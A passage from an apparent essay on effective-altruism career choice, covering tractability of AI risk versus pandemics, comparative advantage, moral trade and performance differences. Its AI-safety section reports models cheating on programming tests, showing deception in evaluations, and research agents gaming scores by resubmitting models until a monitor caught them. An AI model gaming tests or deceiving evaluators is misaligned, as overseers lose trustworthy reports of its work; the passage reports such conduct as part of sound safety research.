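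Some evidence from outside the model supports this. If a field's resources grow exponentially, they double at regular intervals, so logarithmic returns should produce steady progress. Cotton-Barratt points to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a constant rate while resources grew exponentially, and to a similar pattern in American drug approvals. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. Under a square-root law, a newcomer to a field with ten times the workers contributes about a third as much, rather than a tenth as much under a logarithmic law. AI safety is a young field, so each new recruit may reduce the value of the next by less than the standard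 formula implies, though Cotton-Barratt doubts whether counting first-rate contributors measures progress well.

### How much a range of 100 settles

If Kwa is right, A is still the better choice even if Amy concedes Bernard's whole objection, because 300 ÷ 100 makes an additional worker three times as valuable in A as in B. But this assumes that the two causes have equal workforces. If A has ten times as many people, an additional worker there is only 0.3 times as valuable as in B. The table applies the same division to other cases, including the ratios between AI and engineered pandemics, ranging from 3 to 40, that published risk estimates support.

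| Scale of A ÷ scale of B | A is less tractable by | A is more crowded by | Value of one more worker, A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 300 | 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 10 | 4 |

Kwa's argument is therefore most useful to people who believe in enormous differences of scale. Someone who counts future generations, and so puts the scale of AI risk thousands of times above that of malaria, can feel fairly safe from Bernard. The epidemiologist comparing AI with pandemics cannot. Her ratio of scale is small enough for a tenfold difference in tractability to reverse the answer, and a tenfold difference is well inside the range that Kwa considers normal. AI safety's workforce is small by the standards of most fields, so crowding may well favour AI, but she would have to check this for the particular fields she is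 comparing. (One reader of Kwa's post suspected that personal fit can't vary by more than a hundredfold either, which is something that data on job performance can test.)

### Problems outside the range

Kwa names three kinds of problem for which his argument fails. The first kind has a linear structure, such as clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a back garden, where each lorry takes away as much as the last. Only the amount a dollar removes matters, regardless of how much people have already spent. The second kind may be impossible, as teleportation may be under the true laws of physics. The third kind might be possible, but nobody has a plan of attack. Here Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no attack on them.

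Readers suggested other exceptions to logarithmic returns. One wrote that when Covid appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously have achieved almost nothing, because no vaccine could reach billions of people for that price, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a lot. Still, the first million might have been worth spending if it had attracted the rest. The same reader described logarithmic returns as essentially a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, which they should drop once they learn something.

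Another reader had looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat and found no organisation working on it that a donor could fund. That reader thought very high neglect often goes with low tractability because there may be a hidden barrier, such as rules against foreign funding or the lack of anyone to hire the first recruit. A third reader, discussing attempts to steer human culture over the very long term, suggested that experts may have neglected such a project because they tried it and gave up. Without feedback on what works, this reader argued, interventions might differ in tractability by a factor of a million or more. Global health interventions probably stay within Kwa's range, on this view, because donors consider only those with evidence that they already solve a noticeable part of the problem.

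Kwa and a commenter also disagreed about how pessimistic a person can reasonably be. Kwa imagined a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem of unknown difficulty. He thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the pupil might find a trick. The commenter replied that a pupil who can't learn anything new has probably used up every method they know, so a chance below 1% is perfectly reasonable. Kwa wavered, and finally asked whether real research is more like the pupil who can learn or the one who can't. He leaned towards the one who can, because an academic field has far more options than a child working alone.

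One counterexample compares two descriptions of the same work. Suppose a researcher will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part of alignment that will be finished tomorrow" involve the same work today and have the same resources, but they differ greatly in scale. Since the work does the same good under either description, the two problems must differ as much in tractability as in scale. Kwa replied that anyone who knows the work will take 20 years is no longer ignorant of its difficulty, so the logarithmic assumption doesn't apply. The example still shows that tractability depends on how broadly people define a problem.

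### How redrawing a problem changes its score

Lizka Vaintrob developed this point in a 2025 critique of such calculations. She accepts the core of Kwa's argument and thinks the three-factor formula works well for quick comparisons of similar problems that are narrow and well defined, such as malaria and diabetes. She worries about people applying the hundredfold range to broad or speculative problems, where it can overstate the value of working on them.

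She illustrates this with a vaccination project for 100 people. Suppose that doubling the budget would reach ten more of them. Now add to the problem 100,000 other unvaccinated people who live in a war zone and whom the project cannot reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times larger but looks just as neglected, because nobody is spending anything on the new group. An analyst who believes that tractability varies by at most a factor of 100 will divide that 1,000 by no more than 100.

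| Definition of the problem | People in it | Share that a doubling reaches | People that a doubling reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Wider, with the true tractability | 100,100 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Wider, with tractability cut only 100-fold | 100,100 | 0.1% | 100 |

The project now looks ten times better, although the extra money would pay for the same ten vaccinations. This can happen by accident, as Vaintrob says it did when she wrote about how to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. If success in that field means that humanity shares out the resources of other galaxies wisely, the scale is astronomical, but people alive today may be unable to influence most of it.

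A related mistake is to give an approach credit for solving a whole problem when it can solve only part of it. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of AI making the Earth uninhabitable to near zero. If technical research could remove at most half of the AI risk, Ord's ratio of 3 between the risks from AI and engineered pandemics would fall to 1.5 for someone considering a research career. That person should also discount the pandemic risk, because vaccines and air filters couldn't remove all of it either.

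A problem can also be defined more broadly for one factor than for another. Vaintrob's example is "improving institutional decision-making". Better government decisions would be immensely valuable, and few people use that label for their work, but many others already try to make governments more sensible. The equivalent error for AI is to count every way AI could go wrong as the scale, but only self-described safety researchers as the workforce. This leaves out regulators, engineers who make commercial models more reliable, and everyone who will join later. AI safety is gaining attention, and people will automate work on it as soon as they can. Vaintrob expects future investment to be easiest to overlook in problems with either of these features.

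Her remedy is to define the problem by the work a person would actually do, then ask what more of that work would achieve. People who have spent years on AI risk give very different answers.

### Whether anyone has a line of attack on AI risk

The best-known pessimists are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which turned to alignment around 2003. Its leaders reported in 2020 that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI (2024) judged it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It thought most researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the central difficulties. If that is correct, technical alignment falls under Kwa's third exception, at least for the time available.

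Someone who partly accepts MIRI's view can express her doubt as a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that research of the present kind can succeed in time. If doubling the resources would otherwise solve 10% of AI risk, she should now expect it to solve 2%. If she also thinks a doubling would solve 10% of pandemic risk, AI risk is five times less tractable by her estimate. That difference outweighs AI's advantage in scale if AI risk is 3 times larger than pandemic risk, but not if it is 20 or 40 times larger.

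Someone who multiplies her average estimates of scale and tractability will overestimate the value of work on AI risk, because the worlds in which AI is most dangerous are mostly those in which alignment is hardest. Suppose she is evenly split between two views. On the first, the risk is 50% and doubling the effort removes a hundredth of it. On the second, the risk is 1% and doubling the effort removes a fifth of it. The expected reduction is 0.35 percentage points, the average of 0.5 and 0.2. But multiplying the average risk of 25.5% by the average tractability of 10.5% gives 2.7 points, almost eight times too much.

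MIRI responded to its pessimism by staying on the same problem but moving its main effort to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. It called this "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four ways in which countries might respond to advanced AI. MIRI thinks the only one that avoids an unacceptable level of catastrophic harm is for governments to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it for a long halt. For someone choosing a career, this affects fit as well as tractability. If MIRI is right, a gifted machine-learning researcher has less to offer than her skills suggest, and a diplomat may have more. A halt would also give technical research more time, so successful policy work would make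 that research more valuable.

One reader of MIRI's update thought MIRI had given up on research too early. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form original lines of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Progress can look impossible while everyone has the wrong concepts, and then come suddenly. Physicists in the late nineteenth century, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. On this view, the lack of a plan is a reason to recruit people who think differently from those already working on alignment. But such recruits would need an unusual kind of fit, and it is hard for anyone to know in advance that they have it.

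By contrast, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This wouldn't persuade MIRI, which accepts that there is plenty to do but denies that most of it addresses the central problem. The two sides disagree about which failures will matter once AI systems are much more capable than people, and a list of promising projects can't settle that.

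### Work that may do harm

The hundredfold range applies only to work that helps. A commenter on Kwa's post recalled a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, a grant-maker in AI governance, that almost all the interventions he looks into are as likely to make things worse as better. Suppose a project will either reduce the risk or increase it by the same amount. At even odds, its expected effect is zero, however large the budget. At 55 to 45 in favour of helping, the expected effect is a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to help, and at 51 to 49 it is a fiftieth. Tractability can therefore fall far below Kwa's range even on a problem that people can easily affect, because they don't know whether their work will help or harm.

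The remark is less discouraging if people can tell good projects from bad ones. A funder who examines 100 proposals, half of them harmful, and rejects the harmful half is left with 50 that help. Good judgement matters less in bed-net distribution, where the direction of the effect on health is clear and someone with ordinary judgement can do good by following an established method. In AI governance, the same person's expected impact might be zero or negative. This is a reason to treat good judgement as part of personal fit for this work, and to be wary of assuming that a typical extra worker in the field has a positive effect.

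### Alignment failures that have yielded to effort

Some researchers think the risk responds strongly to effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. He described the risk as "very elastic" to effort. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though he acknowledges that several models from late 2024 and 2025 behaved worryingly. One often cheated on programming tests, and another showed high rates of deception in evaluations.

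Experiments that measure how much a given amount of effort achieves provide more direct evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about half an hour on a single chip. The agents saw one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

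Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed, on three to five tests for each failure. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on just one of the tests got zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and banned the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour.

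According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. These methods also beat the untrained model for every failure on a further test that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. If these failures were the whole alignment problem, it would belong near the top of Kwa's range.

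Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison was uneven, because the people had one attempt each while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. A fairer test compares 30 new runs in which agents started from the human ideas with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so for these tasks Chen and colleagues detected no benefit from an experienced person's suggestion.

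In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on a less routine question, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting point and a model trained on correct answers, in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. In another part of their study, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

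For a person considering AI safety, these results suggest that work on measurable failures is clearly tractable but also less neglected, because agents can do it for $4 an hour. If agents came to do as much of this work as a human workforce ten times the present size, logarithmic returns would cut the value of one more person doing the same work by about a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the tests and refining the agents' best ideas, so the value of someone good at inventing tests for failures that nobody has measured would fall less.

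### Failures that nobody can measure

The same optimism isn't warranted for alignment as a whole. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could improve only what a benchmark or automated audit measured, and some failures may be too rare or too new to have either. Nobody checked whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these attempts, and none were included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

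Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models fairly well aligned but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the difficult part lies ahead. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. On either view, success in fixing today's failures is weak evidence about how much doubling the effort would reduce existential risk.

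In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why the remaining work may not be solved in the same way. They concentrate on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't test this by giving a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests prove.

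Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose three separate studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. All three would mislead only once in 1,000 times if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they rested on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to share errors more often than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Agents trained to win human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. In most sciences later experiments expose an error, but here the first clear sign of one might be the release of a dangerous system.

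This matters for Kwa's argument because automation is the most plausible source of the thousandfold increase in effort in his thought experiment. A field of a few thousand people won't grow to a few million, but AI agents might supply that much labour. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this may be necessary, since making superintelligent AI safe could take a huge amount of difficult work and human researchers are slow and scarce. Even if each doubling of effort solved only 1% of the problem, the ten doublings in a thousandfold increase would solve 10%. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, most of the new labour will be useful only where people can check the results. People who can judge safety evidence that no benchmark can score, or find ways to make it easier to check, would then add the most, and a strong record in ordinary machine learning doesn't guarantee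 that someone can do either.

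## Economic models of comparative advantage in career choice

The break-even ratio holds everyone else's career fixed. It leaves out the person who would have had the AI job if the epidemiologist had not taken it, and the chance that somebody will fill her old job. Economists account for these effects with the idea of comparative advantage, which people in effective altruism often shorten to the advice to do what you are comparatively best at. This advice helps only under particular conditions, and even then it is easy to misapply.

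### Two people and two jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018), written mainly by Benjamin Todd, uses an example of two people, Carlie and Dave, who are each choosing between research and outreach. The numbers in the example are units of good done.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both jobs can absorb any number of people, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11. Each picks the job where they do the most good, without needing to know anything about the other.

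Now suppose each job has only one useful post, so a second person in the same job achieves nothing. Putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produces 8, and the reverse produces 6. Dave should therefore do research, although he is four times as productive in outreach as in research and Carlie is twice as good a researcher as Dave. Outreach is still his single-player advantage, the job in which he would have most impact if nobody else adjusted, but research is what 80,000 Hours calls his comparative advantage, the job in which he adds most once the two of them coordinate. His personal fit is also worse in research, where he is half as productive as Carlie, than in outreach, where he is 57% as productive.

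In most jobs a second person is of some use. A gentler model of diminishing returns therefore sets the value produced at √R + √O, where R is the total talent going into research and O is the total going into outreach. Todd also tries R × O, which suits jobs that depend on each other, such as organising an event and publicising it.

| Arrangement | No limit on posts | One useful post in each | √R + √O | R × O |
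|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie outreach, Dave research | 8 | 8 | 3.65 | 7 |
| Carlie research, Dave outreach | 6 | 6 | 3.41 | 8 |
| Both outreach | 11 | 7 at most | 3.32 | 0 |
| Both research | 3 | 2 at most | 1.73 | 0 |

Using square roots gives the same best arrangement as with single posts, but by a smaller margin. Using multiplication reverses the arrangement, so Carlie should be the researcher. Todd's article doesn't show this reversal because the appendix, where he does these calculations, lowers Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3, which makes the two products 7 and 6.

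If each job has one post and the two contributions add, research should go to the person who loses fewer units by leaving outreach. That is Dave, who loses 3 units while Carlie would lose 5. If the contributions multiply, research should go to Carlie, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. This second test is the standard textbook one. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* explains the idea through opportunity cost, which is how much of one product a person forgoes to make another. By that definition, Carlie has the comparative advantage in research even when contributions add and Dave should do it. Two people who knew their own abilities exactly could still take the wrong jobs if they misjudged how the contributions combine.

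Jobs also depend on each other when some people earn to give, which means taking well-paid work to fund others. Todd imagines 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave, with new figures. Each Carlie can produce 3 units of value working for a charity or donate $4, each Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2, and every charity worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn to give, their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn to give instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who together produce only 60 units. The Daves should earn to give, even though each donates half as much as a Carlie would, because moving a Carlie out of charity work loses three times as much value as moving a Dave.

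### When other people's choices matter

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which comparative advantage should change someone's career choice. Each additional person in a job must add less than the one before, or the jobs must depend on one another. The people involved must respond to one another's choices. There must also be a mismatch between the group's skills and its needs.

If a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, who handle things like finance and hiring, and half its members are best at research and half at operations, everyone can follow personal fit. If 70% are best at research, some of the surplus researchers should do operations instead. This can apply even to people with identical abilities. If Dave had the same scores as Carlie, 2 and 7, and each job had only one useful post, one of them should still do research.

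The condition about responding to others is harder to meet. In a market, work that people badly need tends to pay more, and workers move towards it. Charities have no such price, so word of mouth, surveys and hiring decisions have to take its place. Suppose Dave will do outreach whatever happens. Carlie would add nothing as a second person in outreach, so she should do research and add 2, for a total of 6. But an employer who could choose between them would give Carlie the outreach job. She would produce 7 there, which is more than 6 even if Dave does nothing, and the total would be 8 if he took the research job. An employer who can judge applicants well may therefore find the best arrangement without the applicants coordinating.

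In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) recommends applying for jobs before trying to work out one's comparative advantage. West describes people who consider applying to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, but decide to stay where they are because they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database. They overlook demand for their work, and might be more useful to the world as a mediocre graphic designer at the right organisation. Applicants also rarely know who else has applied, whereas the employer does. In West's experience, the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

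Tejas Subramaniam, commenting on West's post, adapts an example from an economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James might mow lawns faster than anyone else in the world, while other celebrities earn more than he does from television commercials. But if he could earn $30,000 from two hours of filming, he should still film the commercial and leave the lawn to the girl next door.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and don't apply at all. In a May 2026 post in *Dawn Drescher's Quick takes*, Drescher describes avoiding almost all jobs in effective altruism for 12 years, partly for fear of displacing a better candidate. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the hiring manager how much the other candidates would achieve in the job and what they would do if they didn't get it. If the runner-up has an excellent alternative, taking the job does more good, because both people end up somewhere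 useful. An applicant can also put a rough price on her work by asking how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in its place.

However, people don't choose careers based on need alone. In the discussion of *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post calling for more work on biological risks from AI, one participant suggests that so many effective altruists choose AI over biology partly because there are few good ways into work on the worst biological threats, where researchers are wary of spreading dangerous information. Another thinks that social effects, higher pay and the excitement of AI probably matter more than how convincing the case for existential risk is. If that is right, a shortage in biosecurity could last for years, and a person deciding alone should take it as given.

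### Why the size of the group matters

In 2018 Denise Melchin, posting as D_M_x, applied these ideas to effective altruist careers in *Comparative advantage in the talent market*. One commenter objected that people with the same values don't need comparative advantage, and should each do whatever achieves the most at the margin. If a community already has 99 operations staff, the hundredth makes important tasks go slightly better and gets some minor ones done, and the next recruit adds about as much.

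The square-root formula supports the commenter's claim about large groups. Suppose other people already supply 100 units of research and 100 of outreach. Carlie and Dave then add 0.54 if both do outreach, but 0.39 if they split in the way that was best when they were alone. Dave's presence in outreach now lowers what Carlie can add there by about 2%, rather than by half, so each can choose without considering the other.

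The objection is too strong for small groups. Carlie and Dave want the same thing, and they still do better at 8 than at 6. They don't need to trade, because neither has to compensate the other, but they do need to coordinate. *Framing Practicum* makes the same point with a planner who runs two orchards and has nobody to trade with. The planner shifts each orchard slightly towards the fruit in which it has a comparative advantage, and ends up with half a unit more bananas and no fewer apples. Comparative advantage therefore matters most to small groups, such as the founders of a charity deciding who runs it or the handful of specialists in a narrow area of AI policy. It matters less in a field of a few thousand people where, with logarithmic returns, one more recruit lowers the value of the next by less than a tenth of a per cent.

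A large group still has to know which skills it lacks, and these change faster than careers do. Another commenter on Melchin's post imagined C, who is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so C takes an operations job and D does research. Later, someone better than C at operations joins, but by then C would find it hard to go back to research. The commenter concluded that people should compare themselves with everyone likely to join during their careers. Someone replied that the community gets better operations in the meantime, which might outweigh the disadvantage.

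Predictions about who will join effective altruism can change the advice for someone like the epidemiologist. One commenter thought that the community would need 5 to 10 times as many people on AI as on biological risk, and that in 2018 it had more than 10 times as many, which favoured biology for anyone equally suited to both. But universities teach roughly as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists together. If future recruits resemble graduates in general, more biologists will join than the field needs, and the same person should lean towards AI. 80,000 Hours also expects the community to become more like the wider population, but it recommends learning about subjects that few people in that population know, such as biological risk. The two recommendations are compatible if most biology graduates know little about engineered pandemics, but in that case the epidemiologist's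 advantage comes much more from her knowledge of them than from her degree.

People also compare themselves with the wrong group. Melchin describes someone whose friends all start new projects and are better at it, and who therefore overlooks that hardly anybody else in the effective altruism movement can do it. Kuhn, in *Some stories about comparative advantage*, suspects that members leave the work of making the movement more diverse to others, whom they imagine to be like their most extroverted friends. The movement contained few such people, so nobody did it. A participant in the discussion of *Effective altruism and free riding* suggests comparing oneself with everyone, by asking how the whole world should ideally divide its effort and then looking for the largest gaps that one is better placed than others to fill. On this approach, a development economist might find that the United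 Nations already employs plenty of people who could do her job.

### Two problems, one 300 times larger

In the earlier example, Carlie and Dave's jobs served the same goal. In this one, they choose between working on AI risk and working on a smaller problem. A typical worker does 300 units of good on AI risk and 1 on the smaller problem. This ratio is at the high end of published opinion, and the example assumes that the two problems are equally tractable and equally crowded. Dave is typical at both. Compared with Dave, Carlie would be 10% better at work on AI risk and 20 times as good at work on the smaller problem. Each problem has one job opening.

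| | AI | Smaller problem |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 330 | 20 |
| Dave | 300 | 1 |

The total is 331 with Carlie in AI and 320 with Dave in AI, so she should take the AI post, even though the smaller problem loses 95% of what she would have done for it. The answer would change only if she were more than 31 times as good as Dave at the smaller problem. That threshold depends on her lead over him in AI. If she were only 1% better than Dave there, she would produce 3 units more than he would in the AI post, and she should leave it to him if she were more than 4 times as good at the smaller problem. Even when one problem is vastly larger, a person who would barely beat the next candidate for a job in it may do more good elsewhere.

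The closer two problems are in importance, the more easily the smaller one can be the better choice. If AI were only 3 times as important, Carlie would contribute 3.3 units there and Dave 3. Their combined contribution would be 4.3 units with Carlie in AI and Dave in the other job, and 23 units with the jobs swapped.

So far a second AI worker has been useless. Suppose instead that AI can use one, and that Dave would add some fraction of what he would have added as the first. He should leave AI if

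fraction < (his fit for the smaller problem ÷ his fit for AI) ÷ 300

If he is equally suited to both, the threshold is 1/300, so he would do more good elsewhere only if he were almost useless as a second AI worker. The table gives the threshold for other ratios of scale and fit.

| AI is larger by | Equally good at both | 3 times better at the smaller problem | 10 times better at the smaller problem |
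|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% | Always leaves |

Whether a second worker's contribution could fall as low as 0.3% depends on why returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic and each field has 1,000 workers, the AI workforce would have to grow to 300,000 before someone equally good at both should prefer the smaller problem. But if AI organisations have money or supervisors for only one more person, the next applicant adds nothing and should go elsewhere, however great the difference in scale. For people who believe in enormous differences of scale, the practical question is therefore whether they can find a useful post at all. Evidence that a field is getting more crowded won't change their minds much, nor should it on their assumptions.

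The epidemiologist is in the lower rows of the table, because estimates put AI risk at about 3 to 40 times pandemic risk. The ratio relevant to her choice may be slightly lower than the published figures suggest. Ajeya Cotra explains that her estimate of 1–3% for biology probably includes people using AI to make weapons, but excludes AI systems releasing a virus to take over. Pandemic defences would also help against such a release, so dividing Cotra's AI estimate by her biology estimate somewhat overstates the advantage of working on AI.

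### Swapping causes

All these calculations assume that everyone involved agrees about what matters. Melchin argues that when people disagree, they should be willing to work on causes they don't consider most important if they have a comparative advantage there within the community. In her example, Allison has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy, but thinks animal suffering is the most important problem. Bettina is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals and now thinks AI is vastly more important. Each could find a passable job in the cause she prefers, but would be much better at a job in the other's cause.

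Melchin gives no figures. Suppose each woman can do 3 units of work in the cause that suits her or 1 in the cause she prefers, and that each thinks her preferred cause is 300 times as important as the other.

| | AI work | Animal work | Value to Bettina | Value to Allison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own priorities | 1 | 1 | 301 | 301 |
| They swap | 3 | 3 | 903 | 903 |
| Both work on AI | 4 | 0 | 1,200 | 4 |
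| Both work on animals | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1,200 |

The swap triples the work done on both causes, so both women prefer it to each working on her own priority, and they don't have to agree on which cause matters more. EA Forum's *Moral trade* uses its title as the name for such deals, in which people with different moral views agree on actions that each thinks make the outcome better. The gain also remains in large groups, because it comes from different priorities, not from a shortage of posts. The commenter who thought comparative advantage was irrelevant among people with the same values accepted that people with different values can benefit from a trade.

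Most possible swaps are less well balanced. Suppose Bettina is 10% better than Allison at AI work and ten times as good at animal work. Swapping would raise the work done for animals from 1 unit to 10 and lower the work done on AI from 1.1 to 1. Bettina values a unit of AI work 300 times as highly as a unit of animal work, so she sees the total fall from 331 to 310 and refuses. Anyone with her values will accept a loss to AI only if animals gain at least 300 times as much work. One commenter, who worked on biological risk while thinking AI the bigger problem, made the general objection that if work on the long-run future is hugely more valuable than work on animal welfare, even someone much better suited to animal welfare may do more good by staying out of it. The objection rules out swaps that noticeably reduce the work done on AI, but not Allison and Bettina's original swap, which gives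 AI a better worker.

The same commenter thought people might do better to argue about which cause matters most than to settle for a trade. In the table, Bettina gains more from persuading Allison to join her in AI (1,200) than from swapping (903). Allison gains just as much from persuading Bettina, so at most one of them can succeed. But people in the movement change their minds about causes, as the commenter had. A swap also makes it less urgent for either woman to find out whether she is wrong.

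Many people told Melchin that nobody would be motivated enough to excel at a job they thought second best. She doubts that this is usually the real reason, because she would then expect far more people to be discussing ways to change their motivation. She also thinks motivation must be somewhat malleable, since many effective altruists have switched causes at least once. She was not very motivated by animal suffering, but thought that watching videos from factory farms would probably change that. The biological-risk commenter was less hopeful, because they had struggled with motivation in public health despite thinking it worthwhile. They also worried that people who train themselves to believe in a cause for convenience may lose the habit of judging causes accurately.

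Another commenter replied that this mainly affects researchers, whose work often involves judging how important their cause is, while someone in software or human resources can do excellent work without a firm view. The biological-risk commenter had the impression that operations staff care about it just as much. Swaps that raise productivity a lot seem more likely to remain worthwhile despite this problem. In the invented example, each woman would have to lose two-thirds of her productivity to wipe out the gain. If swapping made each only 20% more productive, losing one-sixth would be enough, and a person who has lost interest in her job could easily lose that much.

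One partner may also withdraw from a swap partway through. In *Moral Trade*, a philosophy paper, Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and either can end the deal at any time. If Paul goes back to eating meat, Victoria stops giving and has lost little. Career changes are harder to reverse. If Bettina returned to AI after five years, Allison would have spent those years building skills and contacts that might be of little use to animals. One commenter thought the risk was greatest when one partner gains experience that is useful everywhere, such as in operations, and the other gains deep knowledge of a field she doesn't prioritise. This commenter recommended swaps in which both sides would lose about the same by withdrawing, which further narrows the choice of partners. Another doubted that partners of similar ability would find each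 other.

Melchin accepts that direct job swaps are probably impractical in most cases. She proposes instead that a donor give money to the cause a worker leaves. One commenter asked what would happen to the worker if the donor ran out of money or lost interest, and suggested that Allison could ask her AI employer for a higher salary and donate the difference to an animal charity. This looks like the most workable version, because Allison needs no partner, controls the donations, and can leave if the employer stops paying. The donations would have to do more for animals than the 1 unit of work she gives up.

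Melchin's more ambitious suggestion is a change in norms. She thinks effective altruists may be sticking to their favourite causes because they don't expect others to work outside theirs. If those who already do so said so publicly, others might follow. A critic replied that joining a cause also brings it attention and prestige, so people who cooperate without a firm deal may just add to whatever is already popular. The critic would accept only explicit trades between two parties on favourable terms.

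The critic's worry is stronger now than in 2018. Even then, one commenter suspected that people working outside their favourite cause were less common in international development than in AI safety. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who became a biosecurity researcher, has since observed that many senior effective altruists, perhaps most, regard AI as their settled priority for the foreseeable future. So many people are in Bettina's position and few are in Allison's. An Allison can choose among partners and ask for a firm commitment, while most Bettinas will find nobody to swap with. If the general norm were to help wherever one is most useful, machine-learning experts who care most about animals would move into AI, and fewer people would move the other way.

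Swaps between AI and biological risk face less resistance. The biological-risk commenter thought that people concerned with the long-run future generally see both as very important, with AI perhaps more important and biology perhaps more neglected, so it takes little to move a person from one to the other. People also lose less motivation, since someone who moves from AI to pandemics still believes she is doing a very good thing, if not the best.

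## Measured differences in how well people do the same job

Carlie's twentyfold lead over Dave and the threefold gain from swapping Allison and Bettina are invented. To find out how much real people differ, Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Benjamin Todd reviewed research from psychology, economics and the study of scientific careers. *How much does performance differ between people?*, published in 2021, covers how much people's past output varied and how much of that variation anyone could have predicted. Daniel and Todd call the review shallow and warn that they did not double-check every spreadsheet.

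### Differences in hindsight

Daniel and Todd's main measure is the share of all output that comes from the top 1% of people. This share would be 1% if everybody produced the same amount. The table also compares the person at the 99th percentile, who outperforms 99 people in 100, with the median person.

| Measure of output | Share from the top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity, companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator | Over 80% | – |
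| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, authors with at least six weeks | 46% | 26 |
| Income worldwide, 2005 | 21% | 15–19 |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 |
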